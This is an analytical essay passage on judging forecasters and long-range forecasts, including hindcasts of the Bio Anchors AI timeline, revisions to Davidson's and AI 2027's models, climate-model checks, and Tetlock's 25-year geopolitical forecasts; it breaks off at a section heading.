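Suppose a coin toss decides whether the coming year will be wet, with a 90% chance of rain each day, or dry, with a 10% chance. Bob doesn't know which, so he says 50% on the first day and adjusts as he sees the weather. His forecasts are correct given what he has been told, so a test that never rejects a correct theory must pass them. Cara knows the coin landed on wet and says 90% from the start, which makes Bob's early forecasts look poor by comparison.

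After a week or so Bob will have worked out what kind of year it is, and the two will agree. Alice could have worked it out too. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, uses this point to design a test for a tester who has prior beliefs and updates them as data come in. The test can usually separate informed experts from uninformed ones, but it rejects even an informed expert when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself.

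Comparison is more powerful when one expert continues to know more than the other. Suppose half of all days are rainy. Dan says 50% every day, while Cara says 90% on some days and 10% on equally many others, and it rains as often as she forecasts. Both are perfectly calibrated. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking each expert's calibration separately for each forecast the other one makes. When Cara says 90%, it rains 90% of the time but Dan still says 50%, so he fails the test and Cara passes. Alice could also compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. If Cara's forecasts point the right way on nine of the first ten days, they gave the weather over those ten days about 40 times the probability that Dan's did.

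This works only if at least one of the people Alice compares is an informed expert. If they are all ignorant, she will learn only which of them did best. Two experts who make nearly the same forecasts are also hard to tell apart, but then it matters less which one she listens to.

The other way around the impossibility results is to limit the theories that experts may propose. Those results allow any process, including ones that change so erratically that the past is no guide to the future, but scientists usually assume something more orderly. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) consider theories whose unknown quantities can be learned from data, such as the bias of a coin. Their test requires the expert to name a date by which he will know enough to predict future frequencies precisely. An expert who knows the true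 process passes, while an ignorant one can't guarantee a pass. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test for another limited class, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability.

This restriction is harder to justify for the arrival of human-level AI than for coin tosses or rain, because forecasters disagree about what kind of process they are predicting, and the arrival can happen only once, so there is no frequency to check.

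### What a calibrated record is worth

A forecaster with a long, well-calibrated record but no other evidence of skill may know nothing about the subject. Few people randomise their forecasts as Foster and Vohra's method requires, and someone with only five date forecasts couldn't use the method. But five forecasts can look well calibrated by luck. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of five events that are really coin tosses, there is a 47% chance that three or four happen, the closest results to 70% that five events allow. If the events really do have a 70% chance, the figure is 67%.

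The Brier score is harder to fake than calibration. Dan is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, while Cara scores 0.09. A good Brier score still doesn't show that the forecaster found out anything independently. *Calibeating* (2022) proves that forecasters who see a rival's forecasts before making their own can guarantee beating the rival's score by the amount the rival loses through miscalibration.

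Suppose Cara were too cautious and said 70% on days when it rains 90% of the time, and 30% on days when it rains 10% of the time. Her score would be 0.13. Dan could learn from her past errors to say 90% whenever she says 70%, and 10% whenever she says 30%. He would beat her with a score of 0.09 without studying the day's weather conditions himself. His forecasts would be useful to anyone planning a picnic, but he could no longer make good ones if Cara stopped publishing hers.

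## Checking a forecast before its date arrives

Readers can start evaluating a 2020 forecast of transformative AI around 2050 long before that date. They can run the forecast's method on older data, compare its inputs with what has happened since 2020, or check the forecaster's predictions for the years in between.

### Running the method on older data

A *hindcast* of Bio Anchors would apply its method using only the information available in, say, 2000. A forecaster who always answers "thirty years from now" would have given 2030. A method that follows a measured trend should have given roughly 2050, as Bio Anchors did in 2020. The hindcast can test whether the method is sound but not whether the date is accurate, because a method can produce the same wrong year for decades.

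In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary Open Philanthropy claims the report tried to show that the same method, if used in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. Yudkowsky wrote that line, and the real organisation claimed less. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra wouldn't have made a similar estimate in 1990, because there wasn't enough information for one to make much sense. The passages he quotes from her report discuss only later years. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, such as 2025, and to understate it by 2075.

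A hindcast is difficult because Cotra's first input is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. Much of her evidence for it came from neural networks that didn't exist in 2000, so a hindcaster has to guess what figure someone would have chosen then. One reader of the report argued that the figure would have been about the same. Some of Cotra's reference points for comparing machines with brains were other pairs of artificial and natural things, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. These comparisons have little to do with how good AI algorithms were in any particular year.

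If the reader is right, the method doesn't quite name the same year every time. Suppose the requirement is always the same number, measured in the algorithms of the year of writing. Algorithms then improve by about 32% a year (a halving of the requirement every two and a half years), and all the trends together multiply the training a project can afford by about 2.5 a year. A forecaster in 2000 allows for twenty more years of better algorithms than one in 2020, which is a factor of about 250. At 2.5 times a year, that brings the date forward by about six years:

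| Year of forecast | Fixed answer of thirty years | Same requirement, same trends |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2030 | 2044 |
| 2010 | 2040 | 2047 |
| 2020 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 2030 | 2060 | 2053 |

The forecast date slips by three years per decade instead of ten. That would be a respectable result, but the calculation assumes the forecaster in 2000 had trends that fit the next twenty years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the size of AI training runs grew much more slowly before about 2010, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have named a far later year. A defender of the method could answer that chip prices and budgets are the right trends to extend, which may be true but was harder to know in 2000.

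### Technology costs, where hindcasts can be scored

Hindcasts are much more informative about technology costs, because there are many technologies and their later costs are known. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies, including computer memory, solar panels and chemicals. For each past year, they forecast the following years' costs from only the few years of data before it, then compared thousands of these forecasts with the real costs.

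Their model treats the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost falls by some average percentage, plus or minus a random shock. The simplest version shows how the error of a forecast grows:

1. Let σ be the typical size of a yearly shock. Over a horizon of τ years the shocks add up, and their total has a variance of σ²τ.
2. The forecaster doesn't know the true trend and estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. This estimate has a variance of σ²/m.
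3. Any error in the trend is repeated every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and contributes a variance of σ²τ²/m.
4. The variance of the forecast error is therefore σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The second term takes over once the horizon is longer than the record. This is why a long record matters most for a distant forecast. For a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year with yearly shocks of 15%, the formula gives:

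| Horizon | Typical error in cost, 10 years of data | Typical error in cost, 40 years of data | Typical error in date, 10 years of data | Typical error in date, 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.4 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.7 | 7 years | 5 years |
| 30 years | factor of 5.2 | factor of 3.0 | 16 years | 11 years |

The last two columns show how far off the forecaster would be about when the cost reaches a given level. They are approximate because they come from dividing the error in the logarithm of the cost by the yearly fall.

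Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes forecast errors larger than the simple formula implies. Once they accounted for this persistence, the errors matched the theory well. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and horizons fell on nearly the same curve. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested margin of error to a new cost forecast, even for a technology with a short record.

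Bio Anchors could in principle give a tested margin of error for its forecast of computing prices, because a hindcast from 1990 can be checked against actual prices in every year since. It couldn't do the same for its forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, since there is no arrival date yet to check a hindcast against.

### When the method was chosen with the past in view

A hindcast uses old data, but the person running it knows what happened next. Yudkowsky objects in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that somebody looking back can search through a thousand trends and find rules that nobody was using at the time. He expected that in 2040 someone would claim everything since 2020 had happened on trend, and that nobody in 2020 could say which trend it would be. He also suspected that people who already know the answer settle the vague parts of a method. If a rule says that a coin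 comes up heads "on occasions like this", its author can decide afterwards which occasions count.

Suppose a forecaster tries twenty methods that have nothing to do with AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing a hindcast by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the forecaster publishes only that one, readers will see a method with a perfect record. The usual remedy is to choose the method using data up to one date, then test it once on the years after that. But a forecaster who has lived through those years can still be influenced by them when choosing the method.

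Even Farmer and Lafond had some help from hindsight. They left out technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, so their forecast errors apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. An investor in 1970 wouldn't have known which ones those were. People are also more likely to have kept long cost records for technologies that succeeded.

A forecast that somebody published before the event doesn't have this problem, since its author couldn't have fitted it to what came later.

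### Separating the physics from the emissions

Climate scientists have enough old forecasts to check them this way. A climate model's forecast of warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on how much of those gases people emit. Emissions depend mostly on economics and politics, which physicists have no special ability to predict.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 forecasts of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared the forecast warming with the actual warming and found that 10 of the 17 were consistent. They then divided the warming by the change in *forcing*, which is the extra energy reaching the Earth's surface and lower atmosphere because of greenhouse gases and other influences. This ratio measures how much the climate warms per unit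 of forcing.

Suppose a model forecast 0.3°C of warming a decade and assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre, but temperature rose by 0.2°C a decade and forcing by 0.4. The forecast was 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing was 0.5 in both cases, so the error came from the assumed emissions rather than the physics. By this measure, 14 of the 17 forecasts were consistent with what happened. The best-known example is James Hansen's 1988 forecast, whose middle scenario had too much warming largely because it assumed more methane and CFCs (the gases that damage the ozone layer) than actually accumulated in the atmosphere.

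Someone who built sea walls based on Hansen's middle scenario would still have built them too high. But the adjustment matters to a person deciding whether to use such models again with better emissions figures. It is also fair, because the modellers had published their assumptions in advance, as ERDA did with its fusion budgets. Scientists have to estimate the actual forcing, so its size is open to some argument.

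Bio Anchors can be divided in a similar way. Growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms correspond to emissions. The claim that a given amount of effective computation is enough for transformative AI corresponds to the physics. Effective computation is adjusted for better algorithms, so a project that doubles its hardware and halves the computation it needs has four times as much. Hausfather and colleagues could test the physics against measured temperatures, but until transformative AI arrives, people can check only the inputs to Bio Anchors.

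### How the inputs turned out

Astral Codex Ten compares the inputs Cotra and Davidson used with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Davidson's 2023 model succeeded Bio Anchors and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Both forecasters came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, so they in effect foresaw the boom in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early in 2025, cost about $400 million, so Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar training run that year was only a little early.

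The two models left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their biggest error was in the rate of algorithmic improvement, which was about 30% a year in the models. The measured rate is about 200%, meaning that each year the same amount of computation achieved three times as much as the year before.

Cotra's own evidence accounts for only some of the gap. The image-recognition study she relied on implied an improvement of 68% a year, which is less than a quarter of the way from 30% to 200%. She chose a slower rate because she expected progress to be fastest on narrow tasks, but later research found something closer to the opposite, according to Astral Codex Ten. Progress is slow on tasks that AI already does well, because people have found the easy improvements, while progress at the frontier can be ten times faster. For her estimate based on a human childhood, Cotra assumed that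 algorithms could improve only about a hundredfold by the end of the century. With a threefold improvement each year, they would reach that limit in a little over four years.

Yudkowsky had come close to finding this error in 2021. He pointed out that, at Cotra's rate, algorithms had become only about fifty times more efficient since 2006. It should then be possible to match any AI of 2021 using 2006 techniques and fifty times the computing power, and to play professional-level Go using 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He plainly thought this was absurd. This comparison is a good hindcast of a single input because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If the 2006 techniques would have needed far more computation than that, algorithms had been improving faster than Cotra assumed.

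Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from it. He expected researchers to switch to a new approach whose progress wouldn't follow a steady rate of improvement, and he suspected that scaling up existing language models would stop improving them not far beyond GPT-3. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, no such switch had happened and performance had mostly kept rising predictably with scale. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. He had argued that AI would come sooner either because current methods succeeded quickly or because somebody found better ones. So far it looks like the first, which he had thought less likely.

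### What it took to get 2030

With these corrections, growth in effective computation comes out at 10.7 times a year. Astral Codex Ten gives the earlier expectation as 3.6 times. That figure is hard to square with Cotra's date. The same article describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion, and simple division gives the time needed to cover it:

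| Growth in effective computation per year | Years to grow a trillionfold | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Only the first row matches the original forecast. It is also close to the product of Cotra's long-run assumptions, and to the figure John Crox gave for Davidson's model in the February 2025 report card. Astral Codex Ten took its comparison from that report card. The Astral Codex Ten article also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing alone, so the two figures may have been mixed up. Either way, actual growth was much faster than the forecasters expected.

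Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. This leaves out a step. Crox made two changes, and the measured growth rates were only one of them:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | around 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The second change cut the computation required for AI to do all economic tasks from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², about five thousand times less. Crox extrapolated the new figure from his estimate that the best systems of late 2024 represented about 10²⁷ effective operations and could automate about 2.5% of the work of AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in computation, so Crox calculated that going from 2.5% to 100% would take an increase of about two hundred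 thousand times. He supported the 2.5% with tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the AIs matched human researchers who had about four hours. But he described the figure as hard to ground in evidence and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

Crox later arrived at the 2030 date by averaging his scenarios. He expected the growth in computing to slow as training runs became too expensive, and he assumed a different slowdown in each scenario. His aggressive scenario reached full automation by the end of 2026, his central one in 2027 or 2028, and his conservative one around 2035.

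The measured inputs moved the date by five or six years, and a judgement about current AI accounted for much of the remaining change. Astral Codex Ten remarks that 2030 "matches the current vibes", and Yudkowsky was suspicious of thirty-year forecasts for a similar reason. A partial defence is that when effective computation grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by only one year, compared with two and a half years at Cotra's rate. Crox also found his dates fairly stable across different figures for current automation, though he thought that 0.25% or 15% would shift them substantially.

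Algorithmic progress is also harder to measure than physical operations, which researchers can count fairly directly. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is an average over many improvements on different tasks. Crox mentioned that better algorithms may not simply multiply computing power. If they don't, "effective computation" is a rougher measure than it appears in the table.

### A forecast that now looks too late

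Platt's law was a reason to fear that Cotra's date was too early, as the best-known thirty-year forecasts before it had been. Errors in her inputs pushed the date later instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as people's current median. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in an earlier critique that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range that included 200%, the early dates would have had more weight and her median would have mattered less.

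Better inputs still don't settle whether her date is right. Suppose effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2030, then by a factor of 2.5 a year as money runs short. By 2050 it will have grown by about eighteen orders of magnitude, six more than Cotra's central estimate required. If transformative AI needed roughly two million times more computation than she thought, it would still arrive in 2050. That is a big error, but her lowest and highest estimates differed by a factor of 10¹⁷. Her forecast would then be accurate because two large errors had cancelled out.

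There is a little evidence on the requirement itself. Three of Cotra's estimates depended on how long an AI has to work before it gets feedback. Astral Codex Ten notes that by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were getting through tasks that take hours. They hadn't transformed the economy, so the estimate based on the shortest tasks was probably too low. Astral Codex Ten also argues that AGI is unlikely to require tasks that take years, since people can usually divide long projects into shorter ones. This narrows the range from both ends, but the upper limit depends on an argument about how work is organised, which could easily be wrong.

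### AI 2027's early predictions

A forecaster can make checking easier by saying what should happen along the way. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, does this in unusual detail. In its month-by-month story, AI automates programming in early 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence exists by the end of the year. The forecasters chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year at the time. Their medians were somewhat later, so the absence of superintelligence at the end of 2027 would not necessarily refute their forecasts.

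One of the forecasters' predictions was that an AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025. The best systems reached about 75% that summer and about 81% by the end of the year. The prediction was wrong by a strict standard, but it got the direction and most of the improvement right. Someone judging the forecasts for 2027 needs to know how far behind schedule AI was.

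*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the group behind the scenario, used that approach. It found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were about on schedule. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and those without numbers are easier to grade generously. However, the 65% result is unfavorable to them, which suggests that they tried to grade fairly.

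If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 32 months between publication and the end of 2027 become 49, which puts superintelligence in the middle of 2029. But most of the acceleration in the scenario comes after AI has begun to automate research, and the predictions for 2025 hardly test that part.

### Whether the timeline model responds to evidence

The scenario came with a model for forecasting when AI would be able to do all of a top programmer's work. The physicist and blogger titotal (2025) criticized it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main dispute is about the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR had found that this length doubled at a fairly steady rate. The AI 2027 model gave a lot of weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

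That has an odd consequence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total. The length of tasks becomes infinite on a fixed date, wherever it started. To see how much this matters, suppose the goal is an AI that can do tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of work:

| Longest task at the start | Doublings needed | Time at a steady 4.5 months each | Time if each is 10% shorter |
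|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 59 months | 34 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 0.9 milliseconds | 33 | 149 months | 44 months |

An AI that starts out a million times worse takes seven and a half years longer to get there if the doubling time is steady, but only ten months longer if each doubling is shorter than the last. As titotal complained, this second version barely depends on how capable AI is now, which is what one would most expect to matter. That is a serious fault by the standard of soundness, even if the date turns out to be accurate. The model does depend on the length of the first doubling. If that were seven months, the limit would be 70 months instead of 45.

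The forecasters defended the idea of accelerating growth, which one of them had given a 45% probability. The idea is plausible, because a person who can manage a project for a year can probably manage one for two years, so the later doublings may be easier. The forecasters also argued that publishing a flawed model lets other people find the flaws, as had just happened.

In December 2025 they replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published the following April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again after estimating that the length of tasks was doubling every four to four and a half months. Forecasters who always predicted the same number of years ahead wouldn't have moved their dates in both directions.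 Two large revisions within about a year also suggest putting a wide range around whichever date is current.

### What an early marker says about the end date

A prediction that comes true is evidence for the end date only if it was less likely to come true otherwise. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2028. Three hypothetical markers for 2026 would change that figure by very different amounts:

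| Marker for 2026 | Chance if automation comes by 2028 | Chance if it comes later | Reader's 20% after a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone expects it | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
| Forecasters disagree about it | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Surprising even to optimists | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

A hit on the first marker gives the forecast almost no support, because people who expect AI much later also predicted it. A miss counts against the forecast as much as a miss on the second marker would. Forecasters who want credit for early accuracy should therefore name markers that people with later forecasts expect to be missed.

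Crox's scenarios can be checked early because he said what each one would look like. In his aggressive scenario, full automation arrives by the end of 2026. If that were coming, he expected AI to have nearly solved FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by around the end of 2025, leaving aside its hardest tier. By then, the best systems were solving about 40% of the problems outside that tier. This is strong evidence against the aggressive scenario, but it helps much less in choosing between his central and conservative ones, since neither required FrontierMath to be nearly solved that early.

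A long list of markers can also look like more evidence than it is. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and computer use often rise together because they come from the same new model. If ten such increases were independent and each doubled the odds of early automation, a reader who began at 20% would end above 99%. If all ten came from one better model, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the reader should end at about 33%.

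The most useful marker for AI 2027 would be how much AI is speeding up AI research, because the acceleration in its scenario depends on that speedup. It is also one of the hardest markers to measure. A company can count the share of its code that AI writes, but a programmer who gets code in half the time may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. If coding takes up 30% of a project and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project still takes 73% as long, so research moves only about 1.4 times as fast.

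## Whether long-range forecasts can be validated at all

Early markers can show that a forecast is going wrong, but not whether people are any good at forecasting thirty years ahead. Old forecasts could help answer that, since many have reached their dates. Open Philanthropy makes long-range forecasts when deciding on grants and wanted to know how far it could rely on them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence in past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

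### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another forecast from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clearer. The actual level was about 370. The forecast was wrong as stated, though many people would call it a good one, so even a precise forecast needs a margin of error.

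A clear forecast can still be hard to check if nobody kept the right data. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the actual number, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Few forecasters said how confident they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good record if they gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one if they gave each 90%. Readers can't work out the intended probability from words such as "possibly" and "likely", because people use them for very different probabilities.

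Long-range forecasts usually lack a *baseline* too, meaning a simple method's forecast of the same thing. A forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To see whether an elaborate forecast was worth the effort, one could compare it with a continuation of the recent trend or with a poll of educated people from the same time.

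The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent exercises had apparently never checked the forecasts for accuracy. Forecasters who never expect to be scored might prefer an interesting answer to an accurate one.

Even if somebody scored a set of old forecasts properly and one group did best, the group might have done better because of its method, its training or the people who joined it, unless the organisers had assigned people to methods at random. A reader would also have to decide whether those forecasters resemble today's. Muehlhauser thought some of his colleagues had advantages over earlier forecasters, such as training in calibration. But they wrote their questions quickly and often imprecisely, which made their forecasts harder to learn from.

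He wanted experiments that tested many methods on many long-range questions, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result. Most of these obstacles come from how people recorded and organised their forecasts, so a careful forecaster today could avoid them. A different objection applies even to careful forecasters.

### Models that nobody can verify

Governments rely on computer models of rock and groundwater to predict whether buried nuclear waste will stay in place for a very long time. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can ever verify such a model, meaning show that it is true.

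Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in arithmetic, nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Nature is an open system, where something a model leaves out can always interfere. In their example, a person says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person goes out because their mother has died. The statement was sincere but incomplete. On another day, a visitor who finds the person at home with the paper can't conclude that it is raining, because the person may have decided to work in fine weather. Similarly, data that match a model don't prove it, since a different model could have matched them too.

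Errors can also cancel without anyone noticing. Suppose the height of the water table depends on the ratio of how much rain soaks into the ground to how easily water flows through the rock. A modeller who overestimates both by a factor of two will get the right height. But if someone uses the model to predict how fast a leak will spread, the predicted speed will be double the true speed, because water flows too easily in the model.

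Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers later checked a groundwater model's predictions against what had happened. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately. Such models had typically fitted past data well but either misrepresented the system or did not account for a later change in conditions. A good fit to past data therefore does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

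Oreskes and colleagues allow for *confirmation*, which comes in degrees. Each successful prediction makes a model somewhat more likely to be right, and numerous, varied successes give it more support. They want modellers to describe the fit as good or poor and compare it with the fit of other models, instead of declaring the model valid.

They seem right about verification, but their argument applies equally to a forecast for tomorrow. Weather models can't be verified either, yet people sensibly take umbrellas when rain is forecast. The argument also concerns whether models are true, and a forecast can be right or wrong whether or not its model is true. The practical difference between short-range and long-range forecasts is how quickly confirmation builds up. A weather forecaster gets a new test every day, while someone who forecasts thirty years ahead may get one in a career.

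Some of the dispute is about the word "validate". *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others impossible. If validation means proving a model true, nothing in science can be validated, including long-range forecasts. If it means finding out whether a kind of forecast does better than a simple alternative, whether long-range forecasts can be validated depends on what they predict.

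### Easy and hard things to forecast

In 1980, forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high. Population is fairly easy to forecast because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Forecasting the winner of a presidential election 25 years from now is close to impossible, because the candidates may still be at school.

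Long-range forecasting is trivially feasible for some quantities and hopeless for others, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is feasible in general. Useful studies measure which quantities people can forecast, how far ahead, and by how much they beat a simple rule. They also need questions of middling difficulty, because skill makes little difference on the easiest and hardest ones.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

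Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, had collected forecasts on such questions as a sideline to a larger study of expert judgement. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people for the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

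There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear weapons, by their own account of their careers, and nine of the second group counted as experts on borders. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues used three baselines. The easiest to beat, when most of the events don't happen, is someone who always says 50%. A harder opponent says 0% every time. The hardest gives every country the frequency that the events turned out to have, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives Brier scores and leaves out the first baseline:

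| Questions | Events that happened | Always 0% | Always the true frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
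| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was about half that of the hardest baseline to beat. They gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. When experts gave a probability above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Experts did no better than non-experts on borders, but both groups beat the baselines.

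The baselines matter because the choice of countries affects every score. The 42 nuclear questions at each horizon covered countries that could plausibly want a bomb. If Tetlock had added 158 questions about countries like Iceland, and everybody had answered 0%, the experts' 25-year score would have dropped from 0.05 to about 0.01. The score for always answering 0% would also have dropped, from 0.12 to about 0.025, so the ratio between the two would have stayed the same.

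Tetlock had also tried to avoid vague wording. To count as a nuclear power, a country had to declare that it had the weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test explosion. A secession counted only if at least one other country recognised it. People could still argue about some outcomes, so the researchers reclassified the disputed ones and rescored the forecasts. Counting a change to the border between China and India, for example, raised the 25-year error from 0.15 to 0.17 for both experts and non-experts. They also rescored the forecasts as if events that nearly happened had happened. If Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, the nuclear experts' lead over non-experts would have been slightly larger.

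This is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice in the 25-year results because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The statistical tests treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, even though the periods overlap. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance, and they accept that sceptics could call the questions easy and the period unusually calm.

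### Military technology

The most favourable results for long-range technology forecasts come from the US Army. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources, mostly published in the 1990s and including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 judgements of whether the forecasts had come true, each covering the subjects they knew. Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as quite high. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

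Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements, such as one about the "growing role of information", and rewrote the other vague ones. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 provided that research went well, they changed this to a flat statement that it would be available. That makes a forecast easier to score, but the original forecaster may never have believed the new version. The judges still had to guess what some statements meant, and Kott and Perconti acknowledge that different judges may have guessed differently.

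A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology existed anywhere in the developed world as a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, even experimentally. Near misses received partial credit. Kott and Perconti sensibly did not require armies to have adopted the technology, since that depends on politics and wars. But the standard is generous, and the judges assessed each forecast on its own, without comparing the results with those of a simple rule. If early prototypes of a machine already existed in 1996, predicting a working one by 2020 was fairly safe. Muehlhauser lists the study among those that suffer from many of the problems he describes.

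The measured success rate of forecasts depends heavily on the scoring rule. According to Kott and Perconti, a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts of 11 years or more succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter ones. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 1995 forecast for 2020 would therefore succeed only if the technology arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under Fye's rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's. Their rule suits an army that wants to know what it may face in 2020, but it doesn't count a date that is too late as an error, and Cotra now seems to have made that error.

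Accuracy also varies by field. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to judge 100 innovations that two futurists had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Kott and Perconti also found large differences in accuracy between forecasts about information technologies and forecasts about technologies with mainly physical effects. A single success rate for all technology forecasts is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a new forecast in any one field will be.

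### Whether short-range accuracy can stand in

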